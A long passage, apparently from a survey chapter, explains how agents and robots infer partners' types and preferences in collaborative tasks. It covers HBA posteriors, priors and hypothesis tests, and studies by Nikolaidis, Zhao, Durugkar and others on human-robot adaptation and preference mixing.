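Their proof extends a theorem on rational learning that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published in 1993. The original theorem requires absolute continuity, which means that a player's beliefs give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality. A player who satisfies this condition will come to predict the game correctly, whatever strategy she uses. If all the players satisfy it and each maximises expected long-term payoff, play converges to a Nash equilibrium, even if the players do not know each other's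 payoffs.

John Nachbar objects that this may be too much to ask of players who are all learning. Albrecht and colleagues summarise his work as showing that, in certain games and under certain conditions, players cannot both predict correctly and play optimally given their beliefs. For example, if both shelf workers use HBA and each lists only partners who never learn, each worker's best response to its list is to watch the other and adapt. But then neither worker is on the other's list. Adding one kind of learner to both lists may not help, because that also changes the best response. The objection is weaker when the partner follows a fixed habit instead of learning.

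An agent can predict a partner correctly without knowing his type. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, the partner plays C as long as the agent does. If the agent plays D, the partner switches to D for good with probability 0.1 if he is the first type and 0.5 if he is the second. If he switches the first time the agent plays D, the agent's belief that he is the second type rises from 0.5 to 0.83 and stays there, because both types now always play D.

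The product also fails if the partner changes type. For example, if one type always plays A and another always plays B, a partner who switches between them at random will soon have played both actions. Each type then has a likelihood of zero, so the posterior is undefined. Albrecht and colleagues therefore compare the product with two alternatives. All three results in the table assume that the true types are on the list.

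| Posterior | How it combines the probabilities of past actions | When it converges |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Multiplies them over time | The partner keeps one type (predictions become correct, though the type may stay uncertain) |
| Sum | Adds them over time | Types may change at random, but over time they must stop overlapping and stop randomising |
| Correlated | Multiplies them across partners at each step, then adds over time | As for the sum, and one partner's type may depend on another's |

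The conditions on the sum posterior are hard to meet. Types overlap when they give positive probability to the same action, and any two softmax types do. Suppose the shelf observer used the sum with her two types, and the partner preferred A. Each of his choices would add 0.68 on average to the score of the correct type and 0.38 to that of the wrong one, so her belief in the correct type would settle at about 0.64 however long she watched, whereas the product would take it to 1. A method that allows for changes of type can therefore fail to identify a steady preference that people express imperfectly.

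The correlated posterior matters when there are several partners. If two partners never have the same type at the same time, the sum posterior, which treats them separately, ends up giving a quarter of the probability to each of the four combinations, including the two that never occur. The correlated posterior gets this right, but it has to track every combination of types, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of partners.

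### Why the prior still matters

Albrecht and colleagues found that the prior significantly affected long-term payoffs even when the agent soon learned the partner's type. They compared ten ways of setting the prior in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each, and gave HBA ten types, including the true one. HBA often identified the partner after three to five rounds and usually within twenty. But different priors led to different opening moves, and the partner adapted to those moves, so the two players ended up in different patterns of play. Looking further ahead sometimes reduced the prior's effect, because the agent could see how to undo a bad start, and sometimes increased it.

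Some priors were consistently better than a uniform one. In the "utility" prior, a type's probability is proportional to the tenth power of the payoff HBA could earn against it in the first five rounds, so a type against which HBA could earn 20 per cent more gets about six times the probability. This prior raised HBA's own payoffs. A prior built the same way from the partner's payoffs raised the partner's payoffs and the total. A prior that favoured a random half of the types had no consistent effect.

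The experimenters chose the partner's type without regard to these priors, so the priors are not estimates of it. The priors worked because an agent that starts by assuming a profitable partner makes moves that sometimes bring about profitable play. They are risky for an observer who wants to know what her partner prefers, because her early beliefs would reflect what she hopes he is like.

### When the list is wrong

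An agent can finish the task even if its list is wrong. Suppose the partner alternates between the orders, A, B, A, B, and the observer's only hypothesis is A, B, B, A, B, B. She predicts the first two shelves correctly and completes the task straight away. If her only hypothesis is instead B, A, B, A, she picks the wrong order every time. If that hypothesis also allows for an occasional slip, nothing he does is impossible under it. Its posterior then stays at 1 because the list has no alternative, and she still expects to choose the right order for the next shelf.

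Albrecht and colleagues call a list critical if it can trap the agent like this, in a set of states where it believes its actions can complete the task but other actions are needed. They compare HBA using the list with an ideal version that always knows the partner's type. If the list is not critical and HBA only chooses actions that the ideal version might also choose, then without discounting both have the same chance of finishing the task. To guarantee the same chance of finishing within any given number of steps, they use a stronger condition called probabilistic bisimulation. It requires that the states of the two versions' processes can be grouped and matched so that both processes move between matching groups with the same probabilities.

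These conditions concern what the agent does, so a list can be wrong about the partner in any way that doesn't affect the agent's chances. But the agent can't check the conditions, because that requires knowing the partner's true type. A more practical safeguard is to put a general learning model on the list. If that model eventually learns whatever pattern the partner follows, the agent cannot stay trapped.

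### Testing whether a hypothesis is false

The posterior compares the listed types only with each other, which is why the shelf observer could become nearly certain that a coin-tossing partner preferred B. Albrecht and colleagues use a significance test during the task to check whether a type fits at all. At each step, the agent draws imaginary actions from its hypothesis. It scores the real and imaginary sequences, and rejects the hypothesis if the real sequence's score differs from the hypothesis's usual scores by more than chance would explain.

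One of their scores divides the probability that the hypothesis gave to the actual action by the highest probability it gave to any action, and averages this over time. Under the observer's hypothesis that her partner prefers B, a partner who picks B with probability 0.7 would score 0.83 on average, and the coin-tosser would score 0.71. After fifty shelves, that gap is about three times the score's standard deviation, so the coin-tosser's score would give her good reason to doubt her list.

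In simulations of 10,000 steps, with partners whose action probabilities varied at random regardless of what the agent did, the test was often close to 100 per cent accurate at a significance level of 0.01. It did worse with partners who react to the agent. It rarely rejected a true hypothesis but missed many false ones, because the agent never acted in ways that would reveal how the partner differed from the hypothesis. Similarly, an observer who always uses order A cannot tell a partner who always uses A from one who copies her. Having the agent act at random improved the results, though not enough for every class of partner.

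An agent that rejects its whole list could try another list or fall back on a cautious strategy. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *E-HBA*, propose a more gradual response for an agent with several policies of its own to choose from. The agent rates each policy by combining its payoff so far with the future payoff predicted using the listed types, and it gives the predictions less weight when they have been poor. They report large gains when the true type or a similar one is on the list, and otherwise about the same performance as without the method. Their measure of confidence is flawed because a type that gives every action the same probability always scores 1, whatever the partner does.

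### Types with adjustable parameters

A list of fixed types handles differences of degree badly. The shelf observer could replace her two types with a single type whose parameter is the size of the partner's bonus for his preferred order, ranging from 2 for A to 2 for B. If she keeps the same β and the same assumption about what he expects, a bonus of about 0.33 for B would then best fit twenty-five choices of each order. That estimate is still slightly wrong for a partner who tosses a coin, but it is much better than near-certainty that he has the full bonus for B.

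Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, extend the type-based method in this way. The agent keeps a separate parameter estimate for each type on its list. After each action by the partner, it revises the estimates for some or all of the types, then updates its belief about the types using the new values. They compare three ways of revising an estimate:

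- Gradient ascent moves it in the direction that makes the latest action more probable.
- Approximate Bayesian updating keeps a probability distribution over the parameter, in the form of a polynomial, and updates it after each action.
- Global optimisation searches for the values that best explain the whole history.

They tested these in the foraging task with four types, two that choose their own targets and two that follow others. Each type had parameters for skill level and for the radius and angle of its field of view. In 500 games on a 10 × 10 grid with one partner, an agent that knew the true type's parameters finished 98 per cent of the time, and one that used random values finished 71 per cent. With two partners on a larger grid, the rates fell to 79 and 41 per cent. In many of the failures, the agent fell into the trap described above and repeated useless actions indefinitely.

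The agent finished more games with any of the three methods than with random values. Of the three, global optimisation did best and gradient ascent worst. Global optimisation took about a second per update, compared with 0.05 seconds for the Bayesian method. Revising only one type's estimate after each action worked about as well as revising all four. Choosing that type by how much its estimate was likely to change worked better than choosing it by how probable it seemed, because the agent's beliefs often favoured certain types too early.

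The agents' beliefs were less reliable than the completion rates suggest. On the smaller grid, the average final probability of the true type was 0.98 with the correct parameters, but only 0.48 with global optimisation, 0.40 with the Bayesian method and 0.31 with either gradient ascent or random values. With every method, the highest probability given to any type averaged more than 0.9 by the end of a game, so the agents were often confident in the wrong type. These parameters describe what a partner can do and see, so the experiment doesn't show how well the methods would recover the strength of a preference.

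Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also does not apply when the parameter is continuous. Suppose that a partner plays action 1 with a fixed probability δ, and the agent spreads its prior smoothly over all values between 0 and 1. In the long run, the share of 1s will equal δ exactly. The agent gives that event probability zero, as it does for any single value, so absolute continuity fails. However, Albrecht and Stone note that their Bayesian and optimisation methods would still converge to the right δ, and that the theorem guarantees correct predictions of the entire infinite future, which is more than most applications need.

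Later work has used the structure of the task to improve the estimates. In *On-line estimators for ad-hoc task execution*, Shafipour Yourdshahi, do Carmo Alves and colleagues (2022) study teams in which each member decides for itself which task to do next, such as which box to collect. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their estimates of type and parameters become perfect as the number of tasks grows. In most of their simulations, their estimates had smaller errors than those of earlier methods, but the smaller errors led to more completed tasks only in some cases. When the list lacked the partner's true type, their parameter estimates were still better than those of the competing methods, and their type estimates and task performance were similar or better in several cases.

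## A robot that sorts people into working styles

An agent that uses HBA needs someone to write its list of types. A robot can instead learn the list from records of people doing the task. In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tried this with an industrial robot that holds a box while a person refinishes one side of the box. The robot can tilt the box and move it sideways, up or down, and different people want it in different positions.

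A year earlier, *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) used the same method for a simpler task, in which a person places three screws and a robot drills each one. The paper defines a person's type as their preference for some of the robot's actions, whereas most earlier models of this kind tried to infer what people wanted to do themselves.

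Many sequences of actions would finish either task, but the method assumes that people use only a few of them, so a new partner will probably resemble someone in the records.

### From demonstrations to types

Each record is a sequence of alternating human and robot actions, and the person chooses both. In the drilling task, participants swapped roles with the robot and did the drilling themselves to show how they wanted it done.

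The algorithm describes each type z by a transition matrix θ_z, which gives the probability of every action after every possible previous action. The probability of a sequence x under type z is the product of its transitions:

P(x | z) = Π_j θ_z(x_j | x_(j−1)).

The algorithm starts with random matrices. It assigns each sequence to the matrix that makes it most probable, then recalculates each matrix by counting the transitions in the sequences assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

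The drilling task produced two types. "Efficient" people wanted each screw drilled as soon as it was in place, and "safe" people wanted the robot to wait until all three were in. In an efficient sequence, drilling follows each of the three placements, but in a safe one it follows only the last. Counting transitions therefore gives drilling after a placement a probability of 1 in a purely efficient cluster and 1/3 in a purely safe one. On those three transitions, an efficient sequence is 27 times as probable under the efficient cluster's matrix as under the safe cluster's. A safe sequence has probability zero under the efficient matrix, so plain counting can rule out a type after a single slip, as can the assumption that people always take their best action. The matrices also depend only on the previous action, so they can't separate styles that differ only over longer stretches.

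The algorithm requires the number of types as an input. In the drilling study, the researchers ran it 20 times for each number from 2 to 10 and chose the result that scored best on a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. They had 54 sequences from 18 people. When they left out each person in turn and classified that person from the others' data, the result matched a human expert's label 96.5 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this to the clear gap between the two groups, so the figure may not hold for tasks where styles are less distinct.

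In the box task, 15 people gave demonstrations and the algorithm found four types. The types differ in whether the box goes left or right, and whether the robot also tilts and lowers it.

### One reward function per type

The transition matrices describe what people did, but the robot also needs to know what to do in situations that nobody demonstrated. For this, Nikolaidis and colleagues estimate a reward function for each cluster by inverse reinforcement learning. Each state has a list of features φ(s), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s). A policy π can be summarised by the discounted total of each feature that it is expected to collect:

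μ(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)].

The algorithm averages these totals over the cluster's demonstrations and looks for weights that lead to similar totals. It begins with a random policy. In each round, it finds the mixture of its policies so far that comes closest to the people's totals, uses the remaining gap as the new weights, and works out the best policy for those weights. A feature gets a positive weight if people collected more of it than the mixture did. The algorithm stops when the gap is small enough.

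This version of inverse reinforcement learning matches averages and, unlike versions that use softmax choice, assigns no probability to individual actions. The reward describes the whole cluster, so it can't show that one member has much stronger preferences than another.

A simulation of the drilling task shows why rewards are useful. Nikolaidis and colleagues compared their method with cross-training, in which a person and a robot swap roles so the robot can learn a model of that one person. The two methods did about equally well when the simulated people placed the screws as they had in their demonstrations. As they departed from their demonstrations more often, cross-training did worse, but the type-based robot's performance hardly changed. The type-based robot also did about as well as a robot with rewards written by an expert.

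### Planning when only the type is hidden

When a new person arrives, the robot can see the box but not the person's type. It plans with a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a partially observable model that separates the visible part of the state from the hidden part. The box task has 726 visible configurations and four types, which makes 2,904 states, but the robot needs to track only four probabilities, one for each type, so planning takes much less computation. An approximate solver then finds a policy that gives an action for each configuration and belief.

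If the type stays fixed and doesn't affect how the box moves, the robot updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The robot tracked a glove on the person's hand, and an observation function, O, gave the likelihood of each observation for each type.

The researchers set O by hand rather than deriving it from the learned rewards. The robot therefore uses a behaviour type, O, to recognise a person and a preference type, the reward function, to decide how to help. If O were wrong, the robot could misclassify people even if it had learned all four reward functions correctly.

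Nikolaidis and colleagues describe one run of an early version of the box task with two types of people, those who start with the left side and those who start with the right. The person first moves to the right, and the robot's belief shifts towards "right first", but it keeps the box still. The person then walks towards the robot and slightly to the left, the belief shifts towards "left first", and the robot brings the left side round. The robot recognises the type during a single approach, before any refinishing begins. Neither paper reports how many seconds or observations recognition usually took.

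### Why the robot computes no equilibrium

In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues describe such tasks as two-player games with incomplete information but do not solve them as games. Their reasons are similar to those Albrecht and Ramamoorthy gave for HBA, and they add that searching for equilibria is usually intractable.

Here the person is the leader instead. The robot adopts the person's reward function as its own, like the helper who wants to please the owner of the shelf, and maximises its expected value under the current belief. The person's behaviour depends on the state of the task and on their type, but not on the robot's earlier actions. The robot is therefore the only decision-maker in the planning problem, and it chooses a best response, as in HBA.

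### What people said and what the clock showed

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the box robot with 36 people who had not supplied demonstrations. They analysed 30, after dropping two with incomplete surveys and four others at random to keep the groups equal. Each participant worked under three conditions, in an order balanced across the groups:

- The participant told the robot how to move.
- The robot inferred the participant's type and used rewards written by an expert, who had grouped the demonstrators by their final position.
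- The robot inferred the type and used the learned clusters and rewards.

In the surveys, participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions in both automatic conditions than under manual control (p < 0.01). They also found it more responsive with learned rewards than with the expert's (p = 0.01), but not significantly more responsive than under manual control. They rated the two automatic conditions similarly for intelligence, accuracy and trustworthiness. Some liked standing still while the robot positioned itself, but several preferred to be in control or complained of unnecessary movements.

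The timings gave much weaker support:

| Condition | Mean completion time (standard deviation) | Mean time the person was idle (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Person gives the orders | 107.4 s (33.0) | 89.8 s (33.7) |
| Expert's rewards | 111.4 s (8.9) | 92.9 s (7.7) |
| Learned rewards | 102.8 s (8.3) | 85.2 s (8.3) |

The differences between the means were not statistically significant. In every condition, the person was idle about five-sixths of the time. The conditions differed most clearly in spread, because some people found it hard to work out how to turn the box and others did it quickly.

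A later analysis of the same data compared the four places where participants had to stand. The robot with learned rewards was significantly faster than manual control at two of them and significantly slower at one, where a few simple movements were enough. The researchers did this analysis after noticing that times varied by position, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

The experiment also does not isolate the value of inferring a type. Both automatic robots inferred one, and under manual control the person also had to work out and speak every command. A robot that moved by itself but treated everyone alike would have been a better comparison. The experimenters partly created the preferences, since each participant worked from all four places and wanted the box somewhere different each time. The types here are therefore closer to situations than to lasting personal tastes.

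### A partner who may come round

A robot that always defers to a person will also adopt that person's poor methods. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) considers a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door, where its sensor can detect the exit, or so that the robot faces away. The first way is better, but the person may not know this. If the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

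The bounded-memory adaptation model treats each way of turning the table as a mode. The person looks back over the last k steps to judge which mode they and the robot have each been following. If the modes differ, the person switches to the robot's with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. The robot can see the person's mode from the direction they choose, so the hidden variable is now α, the person's adaptability. Adaptability describes how someone responds to disagreement, so it is a parameter of a behaviour type, not a preference.

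The robot starts by treating five values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) as equally likely. When the person and robot have disagreed, the person switches with probability α and refuses with probability 1 − α. Ignoring a small allowance for random actions, one refusal changes the probabilities of the five values to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which lowers the average α from 0.5 to 0.25. If the person switches instead, the average rises to 0.75. The robot learns nothing about α when they already agree.

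Whether the robot should insist also depends on the stakes. Suppose that the better way is worth 10, the other way is worth 8, and each wasted step subtracts 1. If the robot insists once more and gives in if the person doesn't switch, its expected reward is 10p + 7(1 − p), where p is the chance that the person switches. Ignoring the possibility that both switch at once, this is better than giving in immediately when p is above 1/3. The robot should therefore insist at p = 0.5 and yield after one refusal, when p is 0.25. If the better way were worth 20, it should insist whenever p is above 1/13. Nikolaidis (2017), in a thesis also titled *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, describes a robot that always insists because it gains enough from its own goal, and one that always yields because it loses enough from disagreement.

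The robot now maximises its own reward, accounting for how its actions will affect what the person does. But it is still the only decision-maker in the calculation, because the model represents the person as following a rule with some randomness rather than choosing a best response.

### Insisting without losing trust

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn a simulated table and watched videos of the result. They told participants that the table was already turned slightly towards the worse position, to make that position attractive, and excluded anyone who still chose the better one. One robot used the model, another always insisted on the better position, and a third learned the person's preference by cross-training.

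When the robot used the model, 57 per cent of participants ended up working the better way, against 26 per cent after cross-training (p = 0.036). Everyone paired with the robot that always insisted did so too, because they could not finish otherwise. But participants rated that robot less trustworthy than the one that used the model (p = 0.048), and some called it stubborn. Their reported satisfaction did not differ significantly. Since the experimenters had created the initial preference with a small hint, the result shows that a robot can often overturn a mild preference. It might have much less success with people who have a good reason for their preference.

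The memory length k also mattered. In a pilot study with k = 1, the person and the robot sometimes kept switching to each other's modes at the same time. When the person then went back to the original mode, the robot wrongly inferred that the person had adapted, because the robot had used that mode one step earlier. This happened in 23 per cent of cases, so the main experiment used k = 3.

People's willingness to adapt was fairly stable when they repeated the task. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) reports a study of 43 people in which only 13 per cent of those who had not adapted to the robot the first time did so the second time, even though they had come to trust it more. The researchers suggest that success had made these people confident in their own way of doing the task.

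Another 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had refused to adapt in the first task, 79 per cent refused again, while those who had adapted split evenly. Behaviour in the first task explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in the second. Some participants said they didn't give way because the robot had given way before. The model treats α as a fixed trait, but a robot that yields to people who refuse to adapt may make them more likely to refuse again.

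### Later uses

The same group soon extended the model to shared control. In Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues' *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), only the robot can move objects, and neither side's goal is fully visible to the other. In one example, a person uses a joystick to send a robot arm towards one of two bottles, but the robot's model rates the other bottle as the better choice. The arm first moves straight ahead to test whether the person will follow. Teams performed better with this approach than when the robot strictly followed the person's preference, and users' trust remained high.

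Nikolaidis and colleagues also proposed using the clusters from the box study as modes. A robot could then learn the available methods from demonstrations and try to steer people from one to another. Work on learning preferences, such as *Improving through Interaction* (2026), still cites both the 2015 study and the shared-control study.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also groups people by their preferences, but uses their feedback on robot behaviour instead of joint demonstrations. It sorts 30 users into groups across four environments, with 50 pieces of feedback from each, and learns one reward model per group. The 2015 method fixed the clusters before estimating rewards, whereas the newer one alternates between grouping users and learning rewards, so a better reward model can move a user to another group. Users in the same group also share their data from the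 start. The resulting groups were more stable than those from methods that first learn a separate model for each user, which is difficult when each user gives little feedback.

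## Learning how much of the work a person wants to do

The robot that held the box had a fixed job. In many joint tasks, either partner can do most of the steps, so the partners also have to decide who does what.

People differ in how much of a joint task they want to do. In an experiment in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), an automatic procedure gave the person and the robot seven activities each. When participants could choose their own activities, they did 8.7 on average, no two worked in the same pattern, and all but two preferred choosing. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a study of 287 people, found that participants liked AI teammates that left them a meaningful part of the work.

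*Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) treats this preference as the hidden type. In its example, a person and a robot unload a dishwasher. The person doesn't trust the robot with glass or china, and the robot handles plates most safely because they stand upright. A good division gives the robot the plates and cutlery and leaves the person the glasses and other china. To find this division, the robot has to learn the person's preference and account for its own limits.

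### Three rewards added together

Zhao and colleagues call their model Interactive Contribution Preference Learning. In their experiments, the team's reward at each step is a sum of three parts:

R = R_task(s, a_r, a_h, s′) + R_robot(s, a_r, s′) + R_human(s, a_h, s′).

Here s is the state, a_r and a_h are the robot's and the person's actions, and s′ is the next state. The task reward depends on both actions, while each individual reward depends only on that agent's own action, so R_human captures which parts of the work the person would like to do. Both partners know the task reward and the robot's individual reward, but only the person knows R_human. The robot sees the team's total reward only when the task is over, so until then it has to learn from what the person does.

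Both partners try to maximise the whole sum, so this is a collaborative game. The robot's individual reward describes its limits. For example, a glass might have a low value because a two-fingered gripper could drop it.

### What a choice reveals

Suppose one cup and one bowl remain, and each partner will take one. The robot's reward is 7 for the cup and 4 for the bowl. A person who maximises the team's total reward takes the cup only if they value it at least 3 more than the bowl, because the robot loses 3 by getting the bowl instead. Someone who values the cup at 6 and the bowl at 4 will therefore take the bowl. An observer who ignored the robot's reward would conclude that the person prefers the bowl. A robot that takes its own reward into account learns only that the person doesn't prefer the cup by more than 3.

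Zhao and colleagues build this into the likelihood. For each candidate reward function θ, the robot works out the best-case reward of the person's action, which is the team's expected reward if the robot had made the best possible matching move:

r_bc(s, a_h | θ) = max over a_r of Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_r, a_h) · R_θ(s, a_r, a_h, s′).

They then simplify the usual softmax choice. An action scores 0.9 if it has the highest best-case reward under θ and 0.1 otherwise, and its likelihood is proportional to the exponential of β times that score. When β is 1, an action that is best under one hypothesis but not under another multiplies the odds in favor of the first by about 2.23. Starting from an even prior, one such action raises the belief in the first hypothesis to 0.69, and three raise it to 0.92. The score ignores how much better the best action is, so a slightly better action counts as much as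 a far better one.

The robot then predicts the person's next action under each hypothesis and picks the action that maximises the team's expected reward, with each hypothesis weighted by the robot's belief in it. As in HBA, the robot makes a best response to a predicted partner and doesn't search for an equilibrium. After the person acts, the robot updates its beliefs and plans again. Zhao and colleagues call this method the Bayesian Learner.

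### Leaving the person something to choose

The robot's moves also change which contributions the person can still make. Suppose there are three bowls and one cup, and the robot has the same rewards as before. The person values a cup at 10 and a bowl at 4, but the robot thinks it equally likely that these values are reversed. If the robot takes the cup, the person can only take a bowl, which is the best available action under both hypotheses, so the robot's belief stays at 0.5. If the robot takes a bowl first, the person can still take the cup, and the robot learns something about which item the person values more.

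The team also gets 1 point per object, so its total is 26 if the robot starts with a bowl and 23 if it starts with the cup. (The paper reports 25 and 22, but its own rule gives 26 and 23.) Starting with a bowl would not lower the total even if the person preferred bowls, because the robot could take the cup on its second turn and the total would still be 35.

A second method, the Bayesian Information Seeking Learner, looks for such openings. It gives each robot action a bonus based on how much uncertainty the person's most informative next choice could remove. The bonus disappears once the leading hypotheses predict the same action by the person, because learning more would not help with the next move. The method looks only one step ahead for information, so it can miss an opening that takes several moves to create.

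### Simulated partners and a small pilot

Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated table with three objects that differed in weight and fragility. Both agents had to act together to remove a heavy object. Each object cleared earned 2 points, each step subtracted 1, and the simulated person's individual rewards lay between 1 and 10. The robot knew the set of reward values but not which action each belonged to, so its type space always included the person's true rewards. They ran 100 random configurations for six rounds each.

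Of the two rival methods, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning estimated a single reward for the whole team instead of separating the three parts, while pragmatic-pedagogic value alignment assumed that the person chose actions partly to teach the robot. Each robot did well with simulated people who matched its assumptions. A fairer test used simulated people who averaged over everything the robot might do, which none of the robots assumed. When these people made no mistakes, both Bayesian methods reached the optimal reward in later rounds and did better than the teaching-based method.

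The information bonus did not improve results significantly in this task. It made the robot lose reward early on, sometimes by waiting to see what the person did. It was more useful in a second simulated task, where one agent has to lure an enemy spaceship and the other has to shoot it. In one case, both preferred to be the bait, the person strongly and the robot slightly. With the bonus, the robot waited, saw the person take up the bait's position, and became the shooter. Without it, the robot became the bait at once, so the person had to shoot and revealed no preference.

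Five people also tried all four robots in an online version of the table task. These are the average results in the third and last round:

| Robot's method | Share of the optimal reward |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, with information bonus | 86% |
| Bayesian, without the bonus | 72% |
| One reward for the whole team | 62% |
| Assumes that the person is teaching | 48% |

Participants also found the two Bayesian robots easier to work with. Zhao and colleagues ran no statistical tests on this small group, and the ranking could easily change with more people. Scoring teams this way requires knowing each participant's rewards, so the pilot doesn't show that the robot could discover a preference nobody had specified.

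The model leaves out any wishes the person has about the robot's share. For example, R_human cannot express the preference of someone who doesn't want the robot to unload the glasses but doesn't mind who else does. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot no individual reward and uses one set of weights for how the person wants both partners to behave. The robot learns by comparing each of the person's actions with the others available at that moment, and from buttons the person can press to approve or reject what the robot does. In simulations, combining the two sources improved the estimates, and tests with people making pizzas showed a similar trend.

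### Asking for help

A robot can also discuss the division of work. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot uses the conversation so far to estimate the probability p that the person will agree to do a step. It then scores each way of assigning the step and picks the lower score. The person's score is their expected time, multiplied by a factor for the value of human effort and divided by p. The robot's score is its own expected time, including the risk of failure. Suppose a step takes the person 10 seconds and the robot 45, and human effort counts double. At p = 0.8 the person's score is 25, so the robot should ask, but at p = 0.4 it is 50 and the robot should do the step itself. Explicit requests, such as "let me do the lid", limit the allocations the robot considers.

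With 18 participants and three household tasks, the robot's teams finished 78 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent when a language model alone allocated the steps. But the language model often gave the robot steps it could not do, so much of the gap may come from what the robot had learned in simulation about its own limits, rather than from its estimate of the person's willingness. Asking also takes up the person's time. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) assigns separate penalties to giving the person a task, asking them to teach a skill and asking what they prefer.

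### How much weight an agent should give its own preference

Zhao and colleagues simply add the three rewards, which fixes how much each partner's preference counts. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, vary the weights. Agent k maximises

α_k · R_shared + (1 − α_k) · R_k,

where R_k is its individual reward and α_k lies between 0 and 1. An agent with α_k = 1 is completely selfless. The list of every agent's α is the team's mixing scheme. Nobody infers a type here, as each agent learns from its own mixed reward and holds no explicit belief about what the others prefer.

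One might expect any selfishness to harm the task. Durugkar and colleagues show that it needn't, using a game in which each agent acts once. Take the combination of actions with the highest shared reward, and suppose that one agent considers switching to another action while the rest stay put. If the switch would add g to its individual reward and take l from the shared reward, the agent stays as long as

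α_k > g / (g + l).

For example, suppose the audience's enjoyment is 10 if two musicians both play the agreed notes and 4 if one of them plays a favourite note instead. The favourite note is worth 3 more than the agreed note to the musician who plays it. She keeps to the agreed note if her α is above 3/(3 + 6) = 1/3. Switching would lower her mixed reward by 1.5 at α = 0.5 and raise it by 1.2 at α = 0.2.

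If the condition holds for every agent and every alternative action, the best shared outcome is a Nash equilibrium. When every switch to an alternative action would harm the task, each ratio is below 1, so some mixing scheme always works without complete selflessness. However, the condition does not rule out worse equilibria, and the agents might settle on one.

### Why partly selfish teams learned better

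According to this analysis, individual preferences can at best do no harm, but Durugkar and colleagues found in experiments that these preferences often helped. In the first task, four predators had to surround a prey on a 10 × 10 grid within 100 steps. Each predator preferred one of four ways of moving. Three came from known strategies that can catch the prey, and the fourth was to move at random. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to turn each preference into a reward.

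The researchers tried 23 combinations of preferences with many mixing schemes, and completely selfless teams did not perform best. They then searched for a good scheme by training teams with different weights, and after 34 runs found one with weights of 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35, so every agent cared more about its own preference than about the task. This team caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, less than half as many as the strongest baseline.

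In the second task, four agents each played one note at a time and had to form valid chords without repeating themselves. Only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations of notes were valid. In the best scheme, two agents were nearly selfless, with weights of 0.98 and 0.95, and the other two had weights of 0.69 and 0.49. This scheme scored more than three times as high as one in which all four agents were completely selfless.

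Part of the explanation is probably that preferences guide learning. The predators received no shared reward until the episode ended, but their individual rewards depended at every step on whether they were following a familiar strategy, and most of those strategies already worked. This doesn't explain everything, because a moderate mixture also beat selflessness when the preference was for random movement, although performance was worse overall. Durugkar and colleagues don't resolve the gap between theory and experiment. They also measured only performance on the shared task, so the results don't show whether the agents got more of what they preferred. The search also set every agent's weight, which an agent working with a stranger can't do.

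Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, offer another reason why different preferences might help. If two self-driving cars at a crossing both put speed first, they may crash, and if both put safety first, they may both wait. They do better if one favours speed and the other safety. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a small learning step, differences in how agents weight the objectives add to the team's improvement if each agent gives extra weight to the objectives through which it helps the team most.

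Suppose the first car's progress on speed helps the team by 3 and its progress on safety by 1, while for the second car these values are 1 and 3. If the cars share the same weights, which sum to 1, the combined gain is 4 whatever the weights are. If each car puts all its weight on its stronger objective, the gain is 6, but if each puts it all on its weaker one, the gain is 2. Different weights therefore help only when they match the agents' roles. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly fixes the team's priorities and learns a separate set of weights for each agent. In both cases the weights are tools for training a team, whereas nobody chose a person's preferences for the team's benefit. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that, in one of its settings, agents need to know everyone's weights to reach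 equilibrium. Strangers don't have this information about each other.

### When only some goals are shared

In the models so far, both partners want the same task done. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies agents that may have no goal in common, so each must also decide whether to cooperate. For example, two people might both be picking fruit, but one wants apples and the other oranges.

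An agent's type is the set of goals that earn it a reward. Some goals take two agents to reach, and these always give a larger reward than goals one agent can reach alone. A goal is worth pursuing if the agent wants it and either a partner wants it too or the agent can reach it alone. The partner may share all, some or none of the agent's goals, but the agent sees only a noisy cue about what the partner's goals are.

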